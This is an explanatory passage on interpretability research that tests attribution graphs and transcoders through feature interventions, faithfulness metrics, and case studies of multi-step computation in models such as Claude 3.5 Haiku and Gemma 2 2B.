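Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a simpler approach. GPT-5 mini, a small model from OpenAI, describes each feature in a pruned graph of Gemma 2 2B using five passages and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. It then proposes supernodes based on the original prompt and the 50 most influential features. It sorts the remaining features in batches, then merges groups that mean the same thing and drops irrelevant ones. The researchers specify in their instructions how fine the groups should be. On the Dallas prompt, for example, GPT-5 mini may combine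 the neighbouring southern states but should keep Texas separate.

Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a supernode's description and tried to pick which one of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 81% of the time when GPT-5 mini had grouped the top 50 features, 67% when people had grouped them, and 22% when the groups were random. In another test, the model tried to identify passages that activated features in the supernode, and it scored about 82% for both human and automatic groups.

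These tests measure whether a group has a recognisable theme, not whether its members play the same role. A group that a person built around words starting with D could score poorly on the first test and still be the right group for an acronym. GPT-5 mini's higher score is therefore weak evidence that it understands the graph better than people do.

The researchers also checked 100 questions about capitals, where the expected intermediate step was a state or country. GPT-5 mini formed a supernode for this step in 97 cases. It missed the relevant features in two of the other three, and the pruned graph for the third contained none. The method did less well on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work found. It also does not use each feature's layer, its position in the prompt or the graph's edges, all of which are available to a human analyst.

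Annotation cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585. This made it feasible to search for interesting graphs without a particular hypothesis. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia passages, used GPT-5.4 to select ten for human review, and found two of those interesting. One was for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma 2 2B continues with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active although the text never mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

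## Testing the graph by changing features

The local replacement model is built to give the same answer as the original model, so this match is not evidence that the two use the same steps. To test whether they do, researchers change features inside the original model and compare the results with the attribution graph's predictions.

### Same output, different steps

Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement model reaches its output by the same steps as the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note whose results Olah holds with low confidence, shows how a transcoder can lack it. Olah trained transcoders to imitate a tiny network that outputs the absolute value of each input number. About 5% of the training examples were the same input, with a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned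 a feature that recognised this input and produced all three 1s at once. The original network has no such mechanism, because it handles each number separately.

Both networks give the right answer on the repeated input, and their outputs differ only when that input changes. Suppose the first number drops from 1 to 0.9. In the original network, the first output falls to 0.9 and the other two stay at 1. If the transcoder produces all three outputs through its memorised feature, all three fall.

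The memorised feature formed only when the training data repeated an input and training also penalised feature activity. Transcoders for language models meet both conditions, since they are trained with such a penalty on text that contains many repeated passages. In the toy network, Olah largely removed the feature by also penalising the transcoder when its response to small random changes differed from the original's. He doubts that a real transcoder should match these responses exactly, because superposition probably blurs them.

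*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a philosophical version of the same objection. Researchers tend to call a CLT faithful if its outputs match the original model's, but different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The paper compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, which biologists can use to learn about another species only where the two are alike. Interventions partly answer this objection because researchers observe the effect of changing features in the original model, although the features still come from the transcoder.

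### Zeroing, reversing and swapping

The simplest intervention multiplies a feature's activation by a factor $M$. With $M = 0$ the feature disappears, and with $M = -1$ it takes the negative of its original value. In the invented Lyon example, "France" has an activation of 5.0, and all thresholds are zero:

| "France" set to | Input to "say Paris" | Activation of "say Paris" | "Paris" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
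| 5.0 (unchanged) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −5.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

"France" contributes 5.0 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.0 to the logit along its path through "say Paris". Removing it should therefore lower the logit by 2.0, and it does. If effects were linear, reversing it would lower the logit by 4.0, to 0.0. But "say Paris" stops at zero instead of falling to −2.0, and the direct edge from "Lyon" still adds 1.0. With the threshold included, the graph predicts a logit of 1.0, so that result doesn't count against the graph.

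Zeroing a feature is a mild change, as most features are at zero on most text. Activations are never negative when the model runs normally, so reversing a feature can put the model in a state it has never been in. Ameisen and colleagues still often had to use negative multiples before the output changed meaningfully. They describe their choice of strengths as ad hoc, and suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. For example, if an error node also carries some of the information about France, zeroing the "France" features does not remove the information in that node.

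A swap turns off one feature and turns on another that was inactive on the prompt. Suppose the Lyon model also has an "Italy" feature, which promotes "say Rome" with the same weights that connect "France" to "say Paris". A researcher sets "France" to 0 and "Italy" to 5.0. "Say Rome" then receives 4.0 from "Italy" and 3.0 from "say a capital", so the "Rome" logit is 7.0 × 0.5 = 3.5, while the "Paris" logit is 2.0. The model should now answer "Rome".

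Swapping features is a more demanding test than zeroing them, because many kinds of damage can lower the right answer's score but few would make one particular wrong answer win. In the best-known case, replacing "Texas" features with "California" ones made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". However, Ameisen and colleagues often gave the inserted features activations well above their usual range. A swap this strong shows that a route to the new answer exists, but not that the model uses it as much in ordinary text.

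### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

Removing a CLT feature by subtracting its contribution at every layer it writes to while the model runs risks counting its effect twice.

Suppose a feature adds 2 units of some signal to the MLP output of layer 1 and 3 units to that of layer 2. In the original model, layer 2 may produce its 3 units only because it reads the 2 units from layer 1. In that case, if a researcher subtracts the 2 units at layer 1, the 3 units at layer 2 disappear too. Subtracting another 3 at layer 2 then removes 8 units in total, although the feature added only 5. Over many layers, the excess can become large.

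Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record every MLP output.
2. They choose a range of layers and calculate new MLP outputs for that range from the recorded ones.
3. They run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at the new values. Later layers respond freely.

For a feature with activation $a$ and decoder vector $d^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, the new output is

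$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a\,d^{\ell}$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the recorded output. With $M = 0$, the example above loses 2 units at layer 1 and 3 at layer 2, which is the correct total. Layer 2 can't remove anything further, because its output is fixed.

The drawback is that the researcher has to choose where the range ends. If it ends too early, the intervention misses whatever the feature writes to later layers, and if it ends too late, the fixed outputs block the features whose response the researcher wants to see. A range covering the whole model would fix every MLP output and leave no MLP response to test. Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention patterns at their recorded values, as in the graph, so these tests can't detect effects that work by changing those patterns.

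The alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features within the range after each change, so it includes indirect effects there. But the transcoder computes these effects by repeatedly encoding and decoding the model's activity, and its errors can build up. Constrained patching is better for checking a particular edge because it changes less at once and relies more on the original model.

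### The acronym prompt

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promote features for saying each word's first letter in the right place. For example, features for "Analytics" promote "say _A", where the blank stands for any letter. These letter features then promote "say DA_" and "say DAG", which promote the answer.

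Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each supernode by −1 in turn. Suppressing a word weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "Say DA_", as expected if it combines the two letters.

The researchers also tested how deep in the model "Analytics" has its effect. According to the graph, most of this effect passes through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", all in layer 13 or later. They therefore suppressed the "Analytics" features over longer and longer ranges of layers. They expected the effect on "DAG" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because a range extending that far stops those later features from passing on the change.

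Suppressing "say _A" by multiplying its activation by −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, but a factor of −5 had a clear one. The researchers say the first effect was weak because the supernode contains only one feature, whereas "say D_" contains six, and because it influences the answer indirectly, through "say DA_". Both reasons are plausible, but a factor of −5 changes the activation by six times its original size. The experiment supports the claim that "say _A" can influence "DAG". It is much weaker evidence that the feature contributed a lot on this prompt, and the result at −1 suggests that it didn't.

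For each supernode, Ameisen and colleagues ended the range of layers at the one that lowered the answer's logit most. The effects they report are therefore the largest among the end layers they tried.

A graph also predicts which features will not respond when others are changed. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two parallel paths, one from the name and one from the word "sport". Suppressing the features on either path had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a comparatively small effect on the features on the other path. If the two groups of features had been consecutive steps on one path, suppressing the earlier group should have weakened the later one too.

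### Which results are informative

Some of these results were almost inevitable, because an edge and an intervention with the same fixed attention both measure the effect of one feature's decoder vectors on another feature's encoder vector. Ameisen and colleagues note that the experiment is guaranteed to confirm the edge if the patching range ends at the layer where the target feature reads its input.

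Suppose feature A promotes B, B promotes C, and C promotes the output token. Suppressing A lowers B almost automatically. The effects on C and the token are more informative, because the original model's own layers have to pass on the change. On the acronym prompt, suppressing "Digital" predictably weakens "say D_", so the drops in "say DA_" and "DAG" are better evidence.

In the Lyon example, zeroing "France" should lower "say Paris" from 6.0 to 2.0 in almost any such test. The predicted fall in the logit from 4.0 to 2.0 is the real test of the graph. If the logit in the original model fell only to 3.5, some other part of the model would be making up for the loss. That part may be missing from the graph, because a feature that was inactive on the original prompt has no node.

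### Checks on whole graphs

Researchers choose which edges to test, so successful case studies can't show how often a graph is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also ablated (zeroed) every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each ablation changed the model's output probabilities. A feature's influence predicted the change better than its direct edge to the logit, and its activation alone was the worst predictor of the three. This supports using influence to prune graphs.

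On 20 prompts, they also compared the graph's influence between pairs of features with the effect on the later feature when they ablated the earlier one. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph and no effect in the model, or the reverse. But the comparison used absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the graph correctly distinguished promotion from suppression. Each ablation also covered three layers, starting with the feature's own, so some of the effects were nearly guaranteed.

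The hardest check directly compared how the original model and the local replacement model responded to the same change. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between their responses was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, where 0 is a perfect match. Both measures got worse over the following layers.

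Training more features didn't solve this. The largest CLTs were slightly less faithful in direction than smaller ones, and their errors in size grew worse. Per-layer transcoders were about as faithful in direction and had a lower error after one layer, but in the largest ones the error then grew slightly faster.

These figures fit poorly with the many successful case studies, but the case studies used an easier test. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole supernode, picked the layer with the largest effect and checked whether other groups moved in the expected direction. An attribution graph makes much finer predictions, including how one feature at one layer affects any other. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level, and that predictions of effects many layers downstream are much less accurate than predictions of effects a few layers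 away.

### Features that switch on or off

Part of the problem is that an intervention can change which features are active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens with SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Most were TopK SAEs, which score every feature, keep the $k$ highest and set the rest to zero. In the main example, they keep 16 of 32,768 features.

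A small change in the scores can lift a feature from 17th place to 16th. Its activation then jumps from zero to about the level of the cutoff, and another feature drops out. An ordinary attribution graph misses both changes because it keeps the original selection of features.

In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, zeroing one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, features that entered or left it accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. Li then used the graph to predict every feature's new score and selected the top features again. For the main pair, this reduced the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

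However, Li found that reselection made predictions of the model's output worse. He inserted the predicted activations into the model and compared its resulting preference between a correct and an incorrect verb form with the preference the actual intervention produced. The average error was 0.285 logits with reselection and 0.146 without it. Reselection also did worse than predicting no change, which gave an average error of 0.237 logits.

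Li traces this to the SAE's error, the part of the model's activity that the SAE doesn't reproduce. When one feature replaces another, the sum of features changes more than the model's activity does, and a change in the error cancels the excess. The inserted predictions left out this change in the error. Much of the switching reflects how the SAE divides up the activity, so the number of features that switch on or off is a poor measure of how much an intervention disturbed the model.

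It is unclear how far these numbers apply to the graphs used in this field. On a pair of SAEs that keep every positive score, the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075, and reselection lowered it to 0.022. CLT features have individual thresholds, at which their activations also jump, but Li didn't test CLTs. His results support using small interventions. Reducing a feature by a tenth changed the selection in only 19% to 25% of cases, and the ordinary graph's error on the main pair was 0.017. The results also support running the model rather than predicting what it will do. For the 48 interventions at one token position, recomputing the exact activations took 2.93 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the corrected graph.

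### Shortcuts that pass the test

Steps that a CLT skips are harder to catch. The version of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* on LessWrong, an online forum, gives an example with a toy network that determines whether exactly one of *a* and *b* is true and exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. The network's first layer computes the parts of the two comparisons, and a single neuron in its second layer combines them. A CLT trained on this network reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without any active feature in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, with one feature for each of the four inputs that make both conditions true.

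An ordinary intervention could easily miss this. If a researcher zeroes one of the lookup features, the original network's answer changes as the CLT graph predicts, because the feature's contribution includes the intermediate results that the second layer needs. Removing the second-layer neuron does reveal the problem, because the network can then no longer compute the answer, even though the CLT graph has no active feature at that layer.

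Such shortcuts get a small sparsity penalty because the penalty depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors when joined into one. If a feature writes to four layers with vectors of equal length, the joined vector is twice as long as one of them. The penalties for four separate features, each writing to one layer, would add up to about four times the penalty for one.

Two findings suggest that this happens in real language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in each layer. In CLT graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contribution to the top answer came from the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers.

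The researchers also examined how Gemma 2 2B produces the word "sell" when continuing the MIT licence, a standard software licence. Per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. When the researchers reversed them at moderate strength, the model wrote "selling" instead of "sell". Its answer changed similarly on a licence they had made up. They found no such features in the CLT. The per-layer graph therefore suggests that general grammar contributes to the answer, while the CLT graph suggests pure memorisation.

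The intervention on a made-up licence is good evidence that the verb features matter, but it doesn't settle which account of the memorised licence is right. The researchers acknowledge that the model might really use a lookup table and that per-layer transcoders might invent intermediate steps. One commenter objected that the case shows only that this CLT missed a feature. Another argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unusual inputs, and proposed testing the toy model on them. The most direct proposed fix is to penalise each decoder vector separately. A third commenter had tried this for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in the distribution of active features across layers.

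The risk extends beyond transcoders. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* examines language models trained with mostly zero weights to make their circuits readable. It replicates the main results of the original work on these models but also presents evidence that the extracted circuits don't match the models' computations.

### Why faithfulness scores disagree

For circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers, researchers often summarise faithfulness as a single number, the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remains after they ablate everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven published studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

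They then rescored the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small, which had originally recovered 87% of the logit gap between the two names. Replacing activity outside the circuit with values from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing it with averages. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit alone produces a larger logit gap in favor of the right name than the full model does.

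A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit gaps before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the gaps first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Averages also hid large differences between prompts in the real circuit. The middle half of its scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

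Miller and colleagues argue that there is no single correct ablation method, because the choice of method helps define the task. Setting activity to zero removes all the information it carries, including that a name should come next, so this tests a circuit for producing a name at all. Replacing the activity with its average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what distinguishes one name from another, so this tests a circuit for choosing the right name.

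In the Lyon example, zeroing "say a capital" tests what makes the model name a capital, while swapping "France" for "Italy" tests what makes it name Paris instead of Rome. Because the two experiments test different things, they can have different results without either being wrong.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, respond by fixing the tasks and the replacement inputs. They define faithfulness as

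$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit gap between two answers, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. They calculate $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and derive two scores. One is the area under the curve of $f$, which rewards components that help performance. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's. A circuit with $f = 1.3$ therefore gains on the first score and loses on the second, instead of looking better than perfect.

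The method that did best on average estimated the effect of each connection from gradients at several points between the original and replacement inputs. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, its distance score was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On hard grade-school science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.22 and 0.74. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entrants did particularly well by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions.

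Mueller and colleagues also tested whether SAE features help locate a variable, such as the letter of the correct answer. On the easier science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, interventions on selected SAE features had the predicted result in 74% of cases, averaged over layers, compared with 85% for selected raw dimensions of the model's activity. Features that are easy to name are therefore not necessarily better for changing a model.

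A shared procedure makes methods comparable, but no single definition of the task suits every purpose. The benchmark also scores circuits for whole tasks, and its baselines did not include transcoder graphs of single prompts. Ameisen and colleagues add that a mechanism can be important without being necessary, because models often use several in parallel. Removing one may then change little, and testing only for necessity would miss its importance.

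### A checklist for a claimed circuit

- **Original model.** The evidence should come from interventions in the original model, not in the local replacement model.
- **Later steps.** Look for effects at least two steps after the change, and on the output. An effect on the next feature is close to guaranteed.
- **Strength.** Zeroing is the most natural starting point. If an effect appears only at −5, the feature can influence the answer but may have contributed little on the prompt.
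- **Layers.** The researchers should report which layers they changed, and whether they chose the range because it gave the largest effect.
- **Specificity.** Features on other paths should stay roughly as they were, and changing random features by a similar amount shouldn't have the same result.
- **A predicted new answer.** A swap that produces one particular wrong answer is stronger evidence than a fall in the right one.
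- **Attention.** If the researchers froze attention patterns, they should repeat the main test with attention free to change.
- **Skipped steps.** Where a CLT graph goes straight from input to answer, compare it with per-layer transcoders or neurons, and ablate the layers that it skips.
- **Missing activity.** Check how much of the path comes from error nodes, and whether features that were silent on the prompt become active after the change.
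- **Spread.** For a circuit that is meant to cover many prompts, ask for the individual scores and the exact ablation procedure as well as the average.

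## Chains of intermediate steps behind short answers

A model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may have worked out the state first, or it may have recalled the whole answer from similar sentences in its training text. The output is the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's internal steps to tell which happened. The best-known examples come from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Lindsey and colleagues published in March 2025.

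### From Dallas to Austin

The full prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the attribution graph for "Austin", "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both promote "say Austin" features and also raise the "Austin" logit directly.

Other edges run directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, skipping the state. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses the two-step path and this shortcut at the same time.

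The researchers labelled and grouped the features before they ran any interventions, so the results could not influence the labels. They then inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activations. The effects differed between the two branches of the graph:

| Group inhibited | Features that weakened | Features largely unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas", "say Austin" | "Say a capital" |
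| "Capital" | "Say a capital", "say Austin" | "Texas" |

Inhibiting "Dallas" made Haiku name the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "say a capital" made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The "Dallas" branch therefore mostly determines which state the answer belongs to, and the "say a capital" branch determines what kind of word it is.

For the swap test, Lindsey and colleagues first traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The graph had the same shape, with "California" features in the middle and "say Sacramento" features near the end. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from the Oakland graph, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

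Swaps to other places also worked, but places that are not US states needed stronger injections. The researchers suggest that features for these places fit less naturally into the mechanism already active on the prompt. This is plausible because the prompt asks about a state, but it also means that the intermediate step works more easily with some places than with others.

### The same step in open models

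The Texas step also appears in much smaller models. In an August 2025 review on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph of Gemma 2 2B for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". "Texas" features become active before "say Austin" features, and shortcut paths again run directly from Dallas to Austin.

Patel and colleagues tested the intermediate step on the 100 questions they had used to evaluate automatic labelling. The intermediate step was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. In Gemma 2 2B, setting the features for the state or country to zero lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling them raised it. The same happened on questions that the model originally got wrong, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the first step failed. The features for the right state may be active, but too weakly for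 the model to answer with its capital.

An intervention can also make a model give an intermediate step as its answer. Arora and colleagues intervened on groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while it answered the Dallas question. Intervening on a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, with a probability of 93.4%. Intervening on many of the other groups left the probability of "Austin" at about 88% or more.

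All these tests rely on the units in the graph. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested the Texas step without any transcoder. They used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a vector from the middle of the model into words. It measures how a small change at one layer affects the model's output, averaged over many prompts, and so gives each word a direction at that layer. To swap one word for another, the researchers edit the residual stream's vector $x$ at one token position. Let $u$ and $v$ be the directions of the old and new words, each of length one, and let $c = u \cdot x$ be the size of the vector's component along the old word. The edited vector is

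$$x_{\text{new}} = x - c\,u + s\,|c|\,v$$

where $s$ is the strength of the swap. If the component along "Texas" is 3 and the strength is 4, the edit removes the 3 and adds 12 along "California". Everything else in the vector stays the same.

In a chat-trained version of Gemma 3 4B, "Texas" ranked highly at the "Dallas" token from layer 6 of 34. Swapping it for "California" at layer 21, with a strength of 4, changed the answer from "Austin" (92%) to "Sacramento" (89%). Across the researchers' two-step questions, swapping the state or country at the city's token could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. They used only questions the model answered correctly, so these figures describe how it reaches correct answers and don't measure its accuracy.

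A readable word may have no role in the answer. On the Dallas prompt, the lens also shows "Texas" at the last token, at layer 25, just before it shows "Austin". Edits to the state or country at that position showed that the model doesn't use it there, although it looks like the middle of the chain. By that layer, the model has probably already passed the useful information on. In simpler questions about a country's capital, replacing the vector at the country's token changed the answer up to about layer 21 and had no effect afterwards, because later tokens had already received the information they needed. An active feature labeled "Texas" is therefore not necessarily a step in the chain. That also depends on its position and on what happens when it is changed there.

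### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic involves a different kind of chain, in which two incomplete results combine into an exact one. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with "95". The resulting graph has three main paths: one for the last digit, one for the rough size of the sum and one of intermediate precision.

On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 promote a lookup feature, "_6 + _9", where the blank stands for any digits. This feature promotes features for a sum ending in 5. On the rough-size path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

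The lookup step is there for a mathematical reason. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of contributions, one from each number plus a constant. Call this input $h(x, y)$ for the problem $x + y$. Then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same contributions, from 1 and 2 in first place and from 3 and 4 in second. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" has a threshold of zero and reads the two numbers directly. It should be active on 1+4 and 2+3, so the left side must be positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, which makes the feature active on 1+3 or 2+4, where the sum is 4 or 6. No feature can detect a sum correctly in one step. The model needs intermediate features for particular combinations, whose outputs later features can add together.

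Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by setting groups of features to the negative of their original activations:

| Group changed | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Number ending in 6 | 98 |
| Number ending in 9 | 91 |
| Lookup feature "_6 + _9" | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ending in 95 | Spread over a wider range |

The answer 98 fits the idea that the model was now adding 9 to itself, since 9+9 is 18. By the same logic, suppressing the number ending in 9 should produce 92, because 6+6 is 12, but the model gave 91. The researchers therefore warn against reading much into the exact digits. The changes in the features are better evidence. Suppressing either last digit weakened the whole last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact, while suppressing the rough-size inputs did the reverse.

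The lookup feature is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In citations of the journal *Polymer*, the year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. Lindsey and colleagues found "_6 + _9" active when Haiku predicted 1995. When they replaced it with a feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A stored answer to "36+59" couldn't explain this, because neither the plus sign nor 59 appears in the citation.

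Haiku can also use a sum as one step in a larger problem. For example, it completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with "27". The features for 4+5 promote the answer "9", but other features indicate that the expression involves a multiplication after the sum. When those are active, the 4+5 features also promote later features that use 9 as an input.

Ameisen and colleagues say their account broadly agrees with *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), in which Nikankin and colleagues studied neurons and concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. One neuron, for example, promotes answers such as "5" and "005". Nikankin and colleagues classified it under two rules, one for results from 4 to 6 and one for a pattern of digits in the result. No single rule gives the answer, but the right number satisfies more rules than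 other numbers do. Since this study didn't use transcoders, the division into many narrow rules can't be purely a product of transcoder training.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a more unified method in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They argue that models represent each number as a point on a helix, a curve that moves steadily along a line while turning around circles. Models can then add numbers by adding angles, which the researchers call the Clock algorithm. For example, on a circle where one full turn stands for 10, 36 sits at six tenths of a turn, or 216 degrees, and 59 sits at nine tenths, or 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. The extra half turn stands for 5, the last digit of the sum, 95.

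In the model the researchers describe in most detail, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 read the answer from it with help from a few attention heads. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters fitted the activity at the last token better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions. The researchers found similar helices for the sum in the other two models they tested, and take this as compelling evidence that all three use the Clock algorithm.

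The review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues offers a way to reconcile the accounts. Transcoder training rewards features for preserving information but not geometry, so a smooth shape in the model's activity can "shatter" into separate features. A lookup feature for 6 and 9 could then be one small piece of a curved surface. The line-length features in Haiku likewise divided a single curve into ranges.

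The interventions on 36+59 don't show which description is better, because both predict that the last digit and the rough size can change separately. They show that Haiku uses both kinds of information, but not that it stores a separate entry for each of the 100 pairs of last digits.

### One operation in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku, in English, French and Chinese, to complete a sentence with the opposite of "small". They divide the computation into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and a language. In each graph, features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness, and most of these features respond to their concept in several languages. Other features indicate the language of the text, based partly on its opening quotation mark, and help turn the shared concept of largeness into "large", "grand" or the Chinese equivalent.

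Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The other 10 of those 20 were pruned from at least one graph because they had too little influence on the answer in that language. The three circuits therefore share many features but are not identical.

The researchers changed each part separately:

- **Operation.** They suppressed the "opposite" features and inserted features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. Haiku answered with a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
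- **Operand.** They replaced features for small size with features for heat, also from an English prompt. Haiku answered with the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- **Language.** They replaced the features that detect the language of the text. Haiku gave the same answer in the new language.

The first two results are strong evidence for shared steps, because features found in English worked in French and Chinese. However, the synonym features had to be at six times their activation on their original prompt. The change became effective at about four times that activation in all three languages, which suggests that it acts on the same mechanism each time but doesn't show that normal activation would be enough.

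Ordinary attribution graphs also miss the link from the "opposite" features to largeness, because these features seem to promote largeness mainly by changing where attention heads attend, which the graphs don't show. Lindsey and colleagues inferred the link and drew it as a dotted line. They describe it as a kind of counterexample to their own method.

The operand is harder to edit with a lens. Zahedi and colleagues used a lens to try to swap one word for another in English antonym questions on Gemma 3 4B, and the swap succeeded in at most 7% of cases. Copying the entire vector from a prompt with the new word succeeded in 80%, so the vector contained the information but the lens didn't capture it. The researchers suspect that averaging over many prompts removes the meaning of words with many senses, whereas a name like "Texas" has a more consistent effect. A failed lens edit is therefore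 weak evidence that a model has no intermediate step.

### A diagnosis that the prompt never mentions

In the last case, the intermediate step is a diagnosis. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The question is which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Haiku's two most likely answers are visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure.

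The word "preeclampsia" doesn't appear in the prompt, but features for it are active. Some respond most strongly to the word itself, some to the condition's symptoms and others to any discussion of it. In the graph, the pregnancy features promote the preeclampsia features most, followed by the blood pressure features and then those for the other symptoms. The preeclampsia features in turn promote features for further signs of the condition, including the two in Haiku's likely answers. Features for a rival explanation, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, are also active.

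When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the preeclampsia features, features for the related symptoms switched off. Haiku's top suggestion changed to asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of the disorders that were the second candidate in the original graph. If the intervention had simply damaged the model, an unrelated answer would have been more likely.

Another medical prompt, about a 45-year-old man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, gave a less tidy graph. Haiku suggests asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure promote this answer and receive input from the breathlessness and swelling, as a doctor might expect. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, also promote it, but they receive only weak input from the listed symptoms. Asking about chest pain is a good way to tell the two conditions apart, but the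 researchers couldn't determine whether Haiku was comparing them. They found that Haiku often applies many rules of thumb in parallel on such prompts, some medically sounder than others.

### Whether such chains are reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues call the Dallas case "genuine two-step reasoning", meaning that the model works out an intermediate result within a single forward pass and uses it to choose the answer. The claim can be true even if the model can't explain the steps or doesn't take them reliably on other questions.

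Two simpler explanations compete with it. The model could have memorised a direct link from Dallas and "capital" to Austin. Or the two words could be independent cues: "Dallas" promotes everything Texan, "capital" promotes every capital, and Austin wins because it gets support from both. Neither explanation needs a Texas step. The three make different predictions:

| Test | Memorised link | Independent cues | Chain through Texas |
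|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Austin" weakens | Another capital wins | "Texas" weakens and another capital wins |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | Little change | A word that isn't a capital wins | A word that isn't a capital wins |
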